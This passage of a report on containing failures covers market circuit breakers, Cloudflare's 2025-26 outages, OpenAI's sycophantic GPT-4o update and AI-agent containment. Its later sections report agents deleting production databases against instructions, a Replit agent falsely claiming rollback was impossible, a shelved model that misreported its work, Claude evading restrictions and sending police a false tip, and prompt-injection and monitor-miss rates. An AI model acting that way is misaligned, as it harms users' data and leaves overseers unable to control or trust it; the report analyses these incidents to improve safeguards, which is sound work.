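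Chen and his coauthors used a longer record, E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they found volatility and trading volume rose as the market approached the breaker, as their model predicts. But a market close to the breaker has usually just fallen a long way, and the bad news behind the fall could also explain some of the volatility and heavy trading.

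The Chinese evidence is mixed too. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between the 5% and 7% thresholds. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found one in a small group of stocks nearing their own upper price limits, and the effect was stronger when a market-wide halt was more likely. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concluded that the halts failed to stabilize the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to new information. Because the halts occurred on only two days, these studies do not settle how much of the selling the breaker caused.

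It is also uncertain whether the US halts calmed the market. WFE found that returns stabilized and selling pressure eased afterwards. The working group also reports that volatility fell after trading resumed, and concludes that it settled near January's levels. Its detailed results show this mainly for exchange-traded funds, while other stocks stayed about as volatile as on other days that spring. Volatility also tends to fall after the first minutes of a trading day, with or without a halt. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunctioning before the halts and would probably have been fine without them.

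### Where to put the thresholds

A threshold should be well outside a market's ordinary movements, including any extra movement that the breaker causes. Since 1962, the S&P 500 has fallen 7% below the previous day's close only 16 times. China chose a tighter threshold of 5% even though its market was more volatile, and Chen argues that it should have been looser than the American one. A threshold can also be too loose to help, as the 10% rule was in 2010.

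Regulators have to define the threshold so that it represents the same proportional fall as the market grows. The original US circuit breaker halted trading when the Dow fell 250 points, which was 12% in 1988. Exchanges raised the figure to 350 points in January 1997, when that was about 5.4%, but by October the Dow had risen and 350 points was only 4.54%. Percentage thresholds solved this problem. Circuit breakers for fast-growing AI services would have the same problem if their thresholds were fixed numbers.

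The gap to the next threshold has to be larger than the fall that often follows a restart. In March 2020, the S&P 500 fell up to 5.2 percentage points further after a halt, so the six-point gap was just enough. With China's two-point gap, the second threshold would have been 9%, and the same price movements would have closed the market on three of the four days with halts. On 18 March, investors would have been unable to trade during the afternoon's recovery, which left the index down only 5.2%. A wide gap matters most when the next threshold closes the market for the day, because investors then have the most reason to sell before prices reach it.

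Closely linked markets also have to stop together. In each halt in March 2020, all 9,000-plus US stocks and funds stopped trading promptly, but CME stopped its stock index futures manually, about a minute later. Roughly 4,400 contracts were traded during those delays.

Even a well-placed price threshold can be triggered by a sensible reaction to terrible news as well as by a panic. Chen suggests that regulators look for more direct signs of disorderly trading. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* proposes halting trading when volatility, rather than price, reaches a set level. In its model, this weakens the magnet effect. No market-wide halt in 2010, 2016 or 2020 tested that design.

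Limits on a single firm's orders can be much tighter than limits on a whole market. If a limit had stopped Knight's router by mistake, customers could have sent their orders to another broker. There would also have been no magnet effect, because the router could not speed up its trading in anticipation of the limit.

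## Updates sent to everyone at once: Cloudflare and ChatGPT in 2025

Knight Capital's faulty code ran on servers that only Knight used. But in 2025, a faulty update from Cloudflare, whose network delivers websites and protects them from attack, reached much of the web in seconds. Another, from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reached several hundred million people in a couple of days.

Both companies already used staged release, which means giving a change to a small group first and expanding the release only if nothing goes wrong. Cloudflare's faulty changes bypassed the stages, and the damage was obvious within minutes. OpenAI tried its update on a small group of users first, but its measurements didn't show the problem.

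### Cloudflare's outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare's Bot Management product scores every request to a website by how likely it is to come from an automated program, and website owners can block requests with suspicious scores. The machine learning model that produces the scores needs a file listing which features, or traits of a request, to consider. A database query produced a new version of this file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each version to its whole network to keep up with attackers' changing tactics.

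According to Cloudflare's post-mortem (2025), engineers changed the database's permissions at 11:05 UTC. The query did not specify which of two databases to search, so once the change gave it access to both, it returned duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, but the new file contained more than the software's limit of 200. The limit sensibly capped memory use, but the code could not handle a file that exceeded it. The software crashed, and visitors to many websites saw an error page. X, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the services affected, according to the monitoring company ThousandEyes.

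Engineers were introducing the permissions change gradually, one part of the database at a time. The gradual rollout did not limit the damage, because any part that had the change could produce a bad file for the entire network. It also made the fault harder to diagnose. Every five minutes the network received either a good file or a bad one, depending on where the query ran, so it kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on other companies' equipment, went down at the same time by coincidence.

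| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:28 | Customers' websites begin returning errors |
| 11:31 | An automated test detects the problem |
| 13:05 | Engineers switch two services to an older version of the software, which reduces the impact |
| 13:37 | Engineers are confident that the file is the trigger |
| 14:24 | They stop new files from going out and confirm that an old one works |
| 14:30 | Most traffic is flowing again |
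| 17:06 | All services are back to normal |

Cloudflare detected the failure in three minutes but took about two hours to find the cause. Engineers then rolled back to an earlier file, which they tested before sending it everywhere. That was sensible, because Knight Capital's rollback had spread its fault to seven more servers. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan from the following month, puts the outage at about two hours and ten minutes, but the times above imply three hours for most traffic.

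The outage also locked out people who could have worked around it. Customers log in to Cloudflare's dashboard through Turnstile, its own tool for telling humans from bots. Turnstile was down, so anyone not already logged in could not change their settings, for instance to send their traffic another way. Cloudflare's own security systems kept some engineers from the tools they needed. After the repair, so many customers tried to log in at once that the dashboard became hard to reach again for 50 minutes.

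### A kill switch and the outage of 5 December

The second outage came 17 days later, while Cloudflare was trying to protect its customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. Engineers increased the amount of each request that Cloudflare's firewall could inspect, and released the change in stages. An internal testing tool could not handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, the engineers turned it off, using a system that sent the change to every server within seconds.

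They did this with a kill switch designed to disable misbehaving firewall rules. Cloudflare (2025) explains in its post-mortem that nobody had used the switch on this type of rule before, and that using it exposed a bug that had been in the code for years. Websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic returned errors until engineers reversed the change 25 minutes later.

The change that looked trivial went everywhere at once, although the one that looked risky had gone out gradually. Staging only the changes that seem dangerous therefore gives little protection against surprises. A kill switch, like any active limit, also needs testing on every type of component it might have to stop.

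Cloudflare was moving its customers from an older version of its core software to a newer one written in a different programming language. On 18 November, the newer version returned errors. The older one kept traffic flowing but scored every request as coming from a bot, which hurt only customers who blocked bots. On 5 December only the older version failed. Because Cloudflare was running both versions, neither bug had its worst effect on every customer, although Cloudflare was not running both for that purpose.

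### The "fail small" program

Cloudflare already released new software in stages. Its own employees used each release first, followed by growing percentages of customers, starting with those on the free plan, and the system could reverse a bad release automatically. Changes to settings and data files skipped this process and reached 90% of servers within seconds. That speed is useful when attackers are exploiting a new flaw, but *Code Orange* concludes that it is rarely necessary.

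Cloudflare says it completed the resulting "fail small" program by spring 2026. Most internal configuration changes now go through a system called Snapstone, which packages each change and releases it in stages. It monitors measures such as error rates and rolls the change back automatically if they get worse. Cloudflare expects that a file like November's would now affect only a small percentage of traffic.

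Cloudflare has also begun splitting services into independent copies for different groups of customers. Workers, the service that runs customers' own programs, has a separate copy for customers on the free plan, which gets updates first. Cloudflare released changes to it more than 50 times in one week. A bad update should now break service for only a small share of free customers before the system reverses it. This puts most of the risk on free customers, some of whom may depend on the service as much as paying customers do.

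The program also changed what happens when a component receives bad data. A system fails stale if it keeps using its last good configuration, fails open if it continues without the broken function, and fails closed if it stops. Bot Management should now fail stale by rejecting an unreadable file and continuing to use the old one. If there is no old file, it should fail open and let traffic through.

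A service that guards private information should not let everything through when it fails. Access checks people's identity before they can open a company's internal applications. On 18 November it failed closed, so most people could not sign in, but nobody got in without a check. Failing stale is also risky because an old list of permissions might still admit someone who lost their job that morning. As with the valves at Fukushima, the best default depends on the kind of accident, so engineers have to choose one for each component.

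Cloudflare built backup ways for staff to reach 18 key services when the normal login systems are down. Previously, only a handful of people had such access, and only to a few tools. More than 200 staff practiced using the new routes in a drill on 7 April 2026. To prevent the careless error handling behind both outages, the company also introduced mandatory coding rules and uses AI to check code against them.

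### The outage of 20 February 2026

While still working on the program, Cloudflare caused another outage. Some customers bring their own internet addresses to Cloudflare, in blocks called prefixes, and Cloudflare tells the rest of the internet where to find them. Staff removed prefixes by hand when customers asked. To make this safer, engineers wrote an automatic task to find and remove prefixes awaiting deletion.

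*Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the task's request to the database included the label "pending_delete" but mistakenly gave it no value. The database software ignored the empty label and returned every customer prefix, and the task began deleting them all. Tests had covered removals that customers requested, but not a task that ran on its own.

The task deleted prefixes one after another, which gave people time to react. Staff learned of the problem after 17 minutes, and an engineer stopped the task after 50. By then it had deleted about 1,100 of 4,306 prefixes. At that pace, it would have deleted the rest in another two and a half hours.

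Restoring the prefixes took much longer. Cloudflare had restored about 800 by around 20:20, but the other 300 had also lost their settings, and engineers did not finish rebuilding those until 23:03. That was about five hours after the start, although Tuber and Trumic give the total as six hours and seven minutes. If the deletions happened at a steady pace, customers lost at most about 3,000 prefix-hours, roughly 85% of them after the engineer had stopped the task. (The true total is lower, because some customers restored their own prefixes through the dashboard.)

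Tuber and Trumic describe two planned remedies. One is a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or too broadly. If it had tripped after the loss of 1% of prefixes, it would have stopped this task in about two minutes. The other is to keep snapshots of the database's contents so that engineers can quickly return customers to a working state. Neither was finished in February, when the new task was already running on live data. A company that automates a manual procedure should probably install the limits first, because a person deleting prefixes by hand would have noticed the mistake long before the thousandth deletion.

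### Separating customers from one another

Running separate copies of a service can help contain the damage from a company's own bad updates, and from a customer whose traffic crashes every server that handles it. Suppose a company has eight servers and assigns each customer to two of them, so that one can take over if the other fails. If the servers are divided into four fixed pairs, one such customer crashes both servers in a pair, and a quarter of all customers lose service.

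The company could instead assign each customer a random pair of its eight servers, which gives 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 possible pairs. Engineers call this shuffle sharding. One destructive customer still crashes two servers, but only customers assigned the same pair, on average 1 in 28 of the others, lose both of their servers.

| Servers shared with the destructive customer | Possible pairs | Share of customers | Effect |
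|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | about 4% | No service |
| One | 12 | about 43% | Service from one server |
| None | 15 | about 54% | Unaffected |

The company loses two of its eight servers either way, but now only about 1 in 28 customers loses both of theirs. This works only if requests automatically move to the surviving server and that server can handle the load. If a second destructive customer crashes two more servers, 6 of the 28 pairs (21%) have no working server, compared with half of the fixed pairs.

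With 100 servers, there are more than 75 million ways to choose five, so hardly any two customers would share all five. But none of this would have helped on 18 November, because the faulty file went to every server.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of what happened. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

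Some of the replies were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT celebrated "the clean burn of hunger". The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), acknowledges that the model also validated doubts, fueled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

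OpenAI trains its models partly by having them write replies, rating those replies with several reward signals and making highly rated replies more likely. This update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and people sometimes prefer replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had been limiting flattery. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

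The combined update did well in OpenAI's automated tests of skills and behavior. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said that its behavior felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no test in the release process measured it. OpenAI trusted the test results over the testers' impressions and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

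The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured users' approval, which was much the same thing that the new signal rewarded. A model trained to win approval will tend to do well on such a test even if its replies are harmful. A larger or longer trial with the same measures would probably have had the same result.

OpenAI monitored the new version for two days and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, and this quickly reduced the worst effects. On Monday it began a full rollback, which it spread over about 24 hours to keep the service stable. The episode lasted about five days. The software developer Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's second account to a good outage post-mortem, except that the fault was in an AI's personality.

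OpenAI could go back to an earlier version, while a company that withdraws a whole model may not have one. But the earlier version may not have been safe either. The Decoder reports that a New York Times investigation found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. By March 2025, a month before the update, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was receiving emails from users who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody had before. Although such cases can't establish how many crises ChatGPT caused, they suggest that it was already reinforcing some people's delusions before the April update. A rollback could remove only what that update had added.

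### How quickly harm has to appear for staging to work

A staged release limits harm only if the harm becomes visible before the next stage begins. Suppose a service has 100 million users. Its developer gives an update to 1% of them, extends it to 10% after two days and to everyone after four, and withdraws it as soon as anyone notices harm.

| Time until harm is visible | Users reached by then | User-days of exposure | User-days without staging | Reduction |
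|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 million | 0.04 million | 4.2 million | 99% |
| 3 days | 10 million | 12 million | 300 million | 96% |
| 21 days | 100 million | 1,722 million | 2,100 million | 18% |

Staging works very well against a fault like Cloudflare's, which crashes software immediately. It does little against a chatbot that makes people dependent on its approval over three weeks, because everybody has the update by the time the first group shows any effect. Keeping the update at 1% of users for those three weeks would cut exposure by 99%, to 21 million user-days, but the other users would have to wait three weeks for every improvement.

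Rare harms are hard to detect even if they appear quickly. If an update triggers a crisis in one user per million each week, the expected number of cases among 1 million users over two days is 2/7, or about 0.29. The chance of seeing at least one case is 1 − e^(−0.29), or about 25%, and staff might easily mistake a single case for one that would have happened anyway. After the full release, there would be about 100 cases a week. Developers therefore need tests designed to provoke rare, serious harms, and a way for users and doctors to report them.

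Waiting is also dangerous when the update is a safety measure. If Cloudflare had spent three weeks testing its protection against the React flaw, attackers would have had that time to exploit websites that didn't yet have it. A company can reasonably use shorter stages for an urgent repair, as long as it still releases the repair to a small group first and can reverse it.

### What OpenAI has changed since

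After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It added tests for sycophancy to its release process, planned an early trial for users who want to give feedback, and said it would announce even small updates.

Flattery appears to have declined, according to OpenAI's own figures. In targeted tests, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% with GPT-4o to under 6% with GPT-5, according to PCWPlus' *Egy korszak véget ér*. In early measurements of real use, excessive agreement fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. Some users still complain about it, but a reporter who ran five tests for TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* disagreed.

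OpenAI now also tests models on difficult requests taken from real use, according to its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. It released that model in stages in September 2026, starting with a limited set of organizations. Paying ChatGPT users were due to get access within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new model aces the benchmarks* (2026). A few days is long enough to find many technical faults, but probably too short to see how a model affects people who confide in it for months.

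Later that month, OpenAI canceled its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Wall Street Journal reporting, quoted by Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, said the model was not always honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, described a trade-off between keeping a model within the scope of its task and avoiding laziness.

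The cancellation is good evidence that OpenAI will now block a release because of a model's behavior, and it meant that no ChatGPT users were affected. But OpenAI was already looking for deception and overreach, whereas in April 2025 it had no test for the behavior that went wrong, so a new kind of problem could still get through. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

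### Different AI models make many of the same errors

A business that relies on AI could try to protect itself by using models from several developers, either to check one another or to take over when one fails. How well this works depends on whether the models make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions and measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

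| Collection of answers | Models | Agreement when both are wrong | Agreement expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Suppose a business asks two models the same questions and has a person review every disagreement. At the rate of agreement Kim and colleagues measured, the reviewer would see only 40% of the Helm questions that both models got wrong, compared with 67% if the models chose their wrong answers at random.

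Models from the same developer shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different developers and had different designs. On Helm, accuracy mattered more. The results imply that two models from different developers, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, would agree on about 74% of shared errors, compared with 60% for an average pair. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points there, but nearly 7 in the Hugging Face collection, so choosing different developers can still help.

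Some of this agreement may be less worrying than it looks. The chance figures assume that every wrong answer is equally likely to be chosen, but many questions have one wrong answer that would also fool most people. And if the official answer is wrong, two accurate models will agree on the right answer and both be marked wrong. Such errors could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement.

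Kim and colleagues also mention two studies from the same period with similar findings. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, and Wenger and Kenett found that different models' responses to creative tasks resemble one another much more than different people's do. All this work predates the current generation of models. If the link between accuracy and shared errors has continued, today's best models may make fewer errors but share an even larger proportion of them.

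Shared judgments matter most when many organizations use AI for the same decision. Kim and colleagues simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same kind of job. If 20 companies chose at random, about 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interviews. When each company ranked applicants with a randomly chosen AI model, about 20% got none. Many of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but if the models undervalue someone for a bad reason, applying to more companies will not help that person much.

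Using a second AI model to judge the first has the same problem. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models used as judges overrated less accurate models because they marked a wrong answer as correct whenever they would have given the same answer. The overrating was often greater for models from the judge's own developer. A company that tests an update this way should compare a sample of the judge's verdicts with answers that people have checked.

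Having several models is more useful when one developer has an outage or releases a bad update. A business that noticed the flattery in April 2025 could have switched to another company's model, unless that model had the same tendency. But two developers may depend on the same supplier. Cloudflare's November outage affected both OpenAI and Anthropic, so a business that kept one as a fallback for the other could have lost both. Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for Cloudflare's customers, including what they had improvised during the outage and what their planned fallback would be next time. For urgent work, that fallback might have to be a simpler program on the business's own computers, or staff who still know how to do the job by hand.

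## Bounding what one AI agent can reach: Anthropic's products and deleted databases

Staged release limits how many customers receive a faulty model. It does much less to limit the damage when an AI agent makes a destructive mistake inside one customer's systems while the model works normally for everyone else. Coding agents often hold the same passwords and permissions as the people they work for. In July 2025 and April 2026, agents deleted the live data of two small businesses. How much each business lost, and for how long, depended on what the agent had permission to do and where the backups were.

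### Two deleted databases

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an agent from the company Replit. After nine days, the agent deleted the production database, which held live data. It contained records of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes and repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters, but the software did not enforce the freeze. The test version of the app used the same database, although Lemkin had assumed it had its own.

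The agent then wrote that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data anyway, and he wrote in a post reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback had worked. Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, already said that rollbacks covered database changes, but the agent had no access to it. If Lemkin had believed the agent, the loss could have become permanent, because Neon, which supplies Replit's databases, typically keeps their history for no more than seven days.

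The second deletion happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings and vehicles. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS founder Jer Crane, describes an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor. The agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system meant for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company, using an access token it had found in an unrelated file. Staff had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also be used to delete production data.

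The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the volume's backups. The next day, a Saturday, people arrived to collect cars from rental companies that no longer had records of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its customers reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not say whether it could recover the rest of the data.

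Railway restored the data within about a week, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups off site, and that the deletion had made the customer's backups look unavailable. The harm therefore came mostly from the delay. PocketOS could not start the recovery itself or find out that one was possible.

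Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether customers could restrict a Railway token's access. Crane says every token had full powers. Abdelwahab says customers could create tokens limited to a single project or environment, but concedes that the process did not make this option obvious and that the easiest route gave the token too much access. So even by Railway's account, the default was unsafe, and most customers will accept a default.

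Both agents had been given written instructions not to do what they did. Cursor's rules, for example, prohibited the agent from running destructive commands unless the user asked for them. Unlike an instruction, which only makes an action less likely, a missing permission is a passive limit that makes the action impossible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) had listed excessive access to tools as a cause of agent incidents eight months before PocketOS lost its data.

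They also recommend that developers keep logs of what agents do, so that investigators can work out why an incident happened. An agent's own account is a poor substitute for logs. Replit's agent was wrong about the rollback, and the "confession" that Crane published is an explanation the model wrote afterwards, which may not match what led to the deletion.

Replit responded mainly by giving each app separate databases for development and production and restricting the company's agent to the development one by default, which limits how far a mistake can reach. Railway limited how long the damage can last by making data deleted through its API recoverable for 48 hours, as data deleted through its dashboard already was.

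### Why asking for permission did not work well

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described its approach in May 2026 in *How we contain Claude across products*. Its coding agent, Claude Code, originally let Claude read files freely but asked the user before letting it change a file, run a command or use the network. Users approved about 93% of these requests. Anthropic blames approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to each request as the number grows.

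Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the 93% figure does not prove that users were careless. A better measure would be how often users approve harmful requests, but Anthropic gives no figure for that. It does report that fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. Experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted Claude more often while it was working. That may be a sensible way to supervise an agent that goes wrong gradually, but it would not have helped PocketOS, where the whole deletion took nine seconds.

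One way to reduce fatigue is to ask fewer questions. Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, describe a system that sorts actions by how much damage they could do and whether anyone could undo them. It always blocks certain dangerous actions, automatically allows low-risk ones and asks a person about the rest. It still has to classify each action correctly. The PocketOS agent wrote afterwards that it had assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, and a classifier that made the same assumption might have allowed the deletion.

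### Three ways to contain Claude

Anthropic's other approach is to limit what Claude can do, so that less depends on anyone's judgment. Anthropic uses a different design for each of three products.

| Product | Where Claude's code runs | What the code can reach | What the user must judge | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | A temporary container on Anthropic's servers | Files in the current session | No individual commands | No lasting workspace or access to the user's own files |
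| Claude Code | A restricted workspace on the user's computer | Can read files but change only those in the workspace, with no network access by default | Requests for exceptions | Users must understand technical commands |
| Claude Cowork | A virtual machine on the user's computer | Folders the user has selected | Which folders and outside services to connect | Slower start, and security software cannot see inside |

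A container is a sealed compartment for running software. Claude.ai's container lasts for a single session, so a mistake there can do very little harm. But Claude also can't do much useful work there on a user's own projects.

Claude Code needs access to those projects. Anthropic added the restricted workspace after it saw approval fatigue, and requests for permission fell by 84%. That should make it easier to read each request, although Anthropic doesn't say whether people do. A workspace like this would probably have saved PocketOS's database. The agent might still have found the token, but it could not have contacted Railway unless somebody allowed it to use the network.

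Claude Cowork is for office workers, many of whom can't tell whether a technical command is safe. It uses a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Claude can damage the folders that the user shares with this machine, but passwords stay outside it. Users can also make a shared folder read-only, or let Claude change its files but not delete them.

The first version of Cowork ran the whole agent inside the virtual machine. This gave strong protection, because no program outside the machine could grant Claude an exception. But when the machine failed to start, Cowork did not work at all. Anthropic then moved the part of the agent that plans and talks to the user out of the machine, while the code that Claude executes still runs inside it. Claude can now help diagnose a failed start, and Anthropic says the change made little difference to security.

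The virtual machine also shuts out the software that companies use to watch their computers for attacks. Administrators can retrieve logs later but cannot monitor Claude's activity live. A tight boundary can therefore limit how far a failure spreads but let it last longer, because nobody notices it until they read the logs.

### What an automatic check misses

Claude Code also has an automatic mode, in which a second AI model reviews commands in place of the user. According to Anthropic, it catches about 83% of overeager actions, those that go beyond what the user wanted, before Claude carries them out. The other 17% get through. If the check has the same independent chance of missing each action, the chance that at least one of n overeager actions gets through is

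1 − 0.83^n

This is 17% for one action, 53% for four and 84% for ten.

How much the missed actions matter depends on what the agents can reach. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 overeager actions a year, ten of which would delete the production database. In the table, the boundary keeps the agents away from that database and has no gaps.

| Protection | Overeager actions carried out | Expected deletions of production data |
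|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1,000 | 10 |
| Automatic check only | 170 | 1.7 |
| Boundary only | 1,000 | 0 |
| Both | 170 | 0 |

With the check alone, the company has an 84% chance of losing its production database at least once during the year. With the boundary alone, the database is safe, but the agents can still damage their own workspace 1,000 times. Using both reduces that to 170. The check may do better or worse than average on the most destructive actions, and if it misses one action, it will probably miss similar ones.

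Making the check stricter would produce more false alarms. It now blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If ten commands in 10,000 are overeager, the check blocks about eight of those and 40 harmless ones, so five out of six alarms are false. A person who had to review them all could soon develop approval fatigue again.

Attackers are harder to defend against than accidents because they can keep trying. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page. On one benchmark, these attacks succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt, but 5% to 6% of the time when the attacker could make 100 attempts and adapt them. For this reason, Anthropic recommends designing the boundary first and relying on the model's behavior second.

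### Where Anthropic's boundaries failed

Anthropic's boundaries also had gaps. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outside researchers reported three weaknesses in code that Claude Code ran before the user agreed to anything. In the most direct case, Claude Code acted on a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project. Anthropic fixed all three by making the software wait for the user's answer.

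In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested a different weakness by tricking an employee into giving Claude harmful instructions that looked like routine work. Claude sent confidential login details out of the company in 24 of 25 attempts. Claude's defenses against manipulation check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants, but these came from the user. Anthropic thinks a human contractor would have done the same. Only limits on which files Claude could read, or where it could send them, would have stopped the leaks.

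A third gap was in Cowork, which has to communicate with Anthropic's servers to work. An outside researcher showed that an attacker could use this permitted connection to receive a user's files. The files got out even though the boundary worked as intended, much as hydrogen reached Unit 4 at Fukushima through pipes that engineers had installed for a good reason. Anthropic now blocks requests that do not belong to the user's session.

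Anthropic concludes that the well-tested components, such as the virtual machine software, held up, while its own additions were the weak points. That is plausible, since attackers and researchers have tested the standard components for many years, but it is one company's account of the problems it knows about. The gap in Cowork may be the most useful example for someone who wants to contain an agent, because permission to contact a server includes permission to do everything the server allows.

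### Undo as a limit on duration

Even a perfect boundary does not protect the files inside it, so someone must be able to repair them. In *GoEX*, an early proposal for this from 2024, Patil and colleagues argued that people often find it easier to judge an agent's action after seeing the result than to approve it in advance. Waiting until afterward is safe only if the system can undo the action or confine the damage it might do. The incidents of 2025 and 2026 show what undoing an agent's action requires in practice.

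First, the backups have to be somewhere the agent cannot delete them. Crane notes that a backup stored in the same volume as the original gives no protection when somebody deletes the volume. Similarly, an undo function with a 48-hour delay is useless if the agent has permission to cancel the delay.

The delay also has to be longer than people take to notice the mistake. Crane noticed PocketOS's loss quickly enough to contact Railway's management within ten minutes, so 48 hours would have been ample. But if an agent deletes a little-used database on Friday evening and nobody looks at it until Monday morning, the 48 hours will have run out. Seven days of history would cover that case, but not a subtle error in the accounts that somebody finds at the end of the month.

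Trial runs let people see what an action would do before it affects anything real. Railway's customers can collect changes and review them before they take effect. Neon can create a branch of a database as it stood at a chosen moment, without copying all the data. A test version of the app can then read and change the branch without affecting the production database, so an agent could try a risky change there first.

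Finally, companies need to test data recovery before they depend on it. Replit's agent gave Lemkin a wrong answer about recovery, and Railway's staff gave Crane no answer for over a day. Replit and Railway both had working backups. A practice restoration would have shown their customers what was possible and how long it would take, as black-start tests do for power grids.

Rolling back removes good changes along with bad ones. According to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*, each checkpoint captures the code, the files, the conversation with the agent and any connected databases. If a user notices an error after five days and returns everything to the last checkpoint before the error, the user also loses five days of legitimate work. Restoring only the damaged records avoids this, but someone has to identify them first.

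Some actions cannot be undone at all. No backup can retrieve a customer list that an agent has sent to a stranger.

### Unintended actions on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had taken actions of this kind during tests and internal use. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes four types of behavior: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, working around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and evading limits on Claude's own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact.

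In the most widely reported case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, "but the instructions did not rule out form submissions". The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the website had not given one.

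The tip was dated 18 July, and Anthropic told the police about it 81 days later, on 7 October, according to CBS News (2026). That is far longer than the undo periods at Railway or Replit. Police described it as a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip and called it unacceptable. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that they had not known about the tip until then and found it marked as spam when they searched their records. The website's handling of spam, rather than any limit of Anthropic's own, had kept investigators from wasting time on it.

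A list of prohibited actions covers only what its writers thought of. A web tool that could read pages but not submit forms would have prevented the tip even if nobody had foreseen it. It would also have made the test less realistic, since real users want agents to fill in forms.

Anthropic says that most of the behavior it found was "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task. The company is changing its training to make this less likely. It has also turned off live internet access for all internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Cutting access first is sensible because it works immediately and does not depend on the monitoring that failed for 81 days. However, it covers only Anthropic's evaluations, and many customers' agents use live websites every day.

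### Whether containment encourages riskier agents

If a boundary makes each failure less harmful, developers may respond by running more agents, supervising them less or giving them more power, which could increase the total harm. Suppose a boundary cuts the average harm per failure by 90%, and a company responds by giving its agents 15 times as many tasks. If the failure rate per task stays the same, total harm rises by half.

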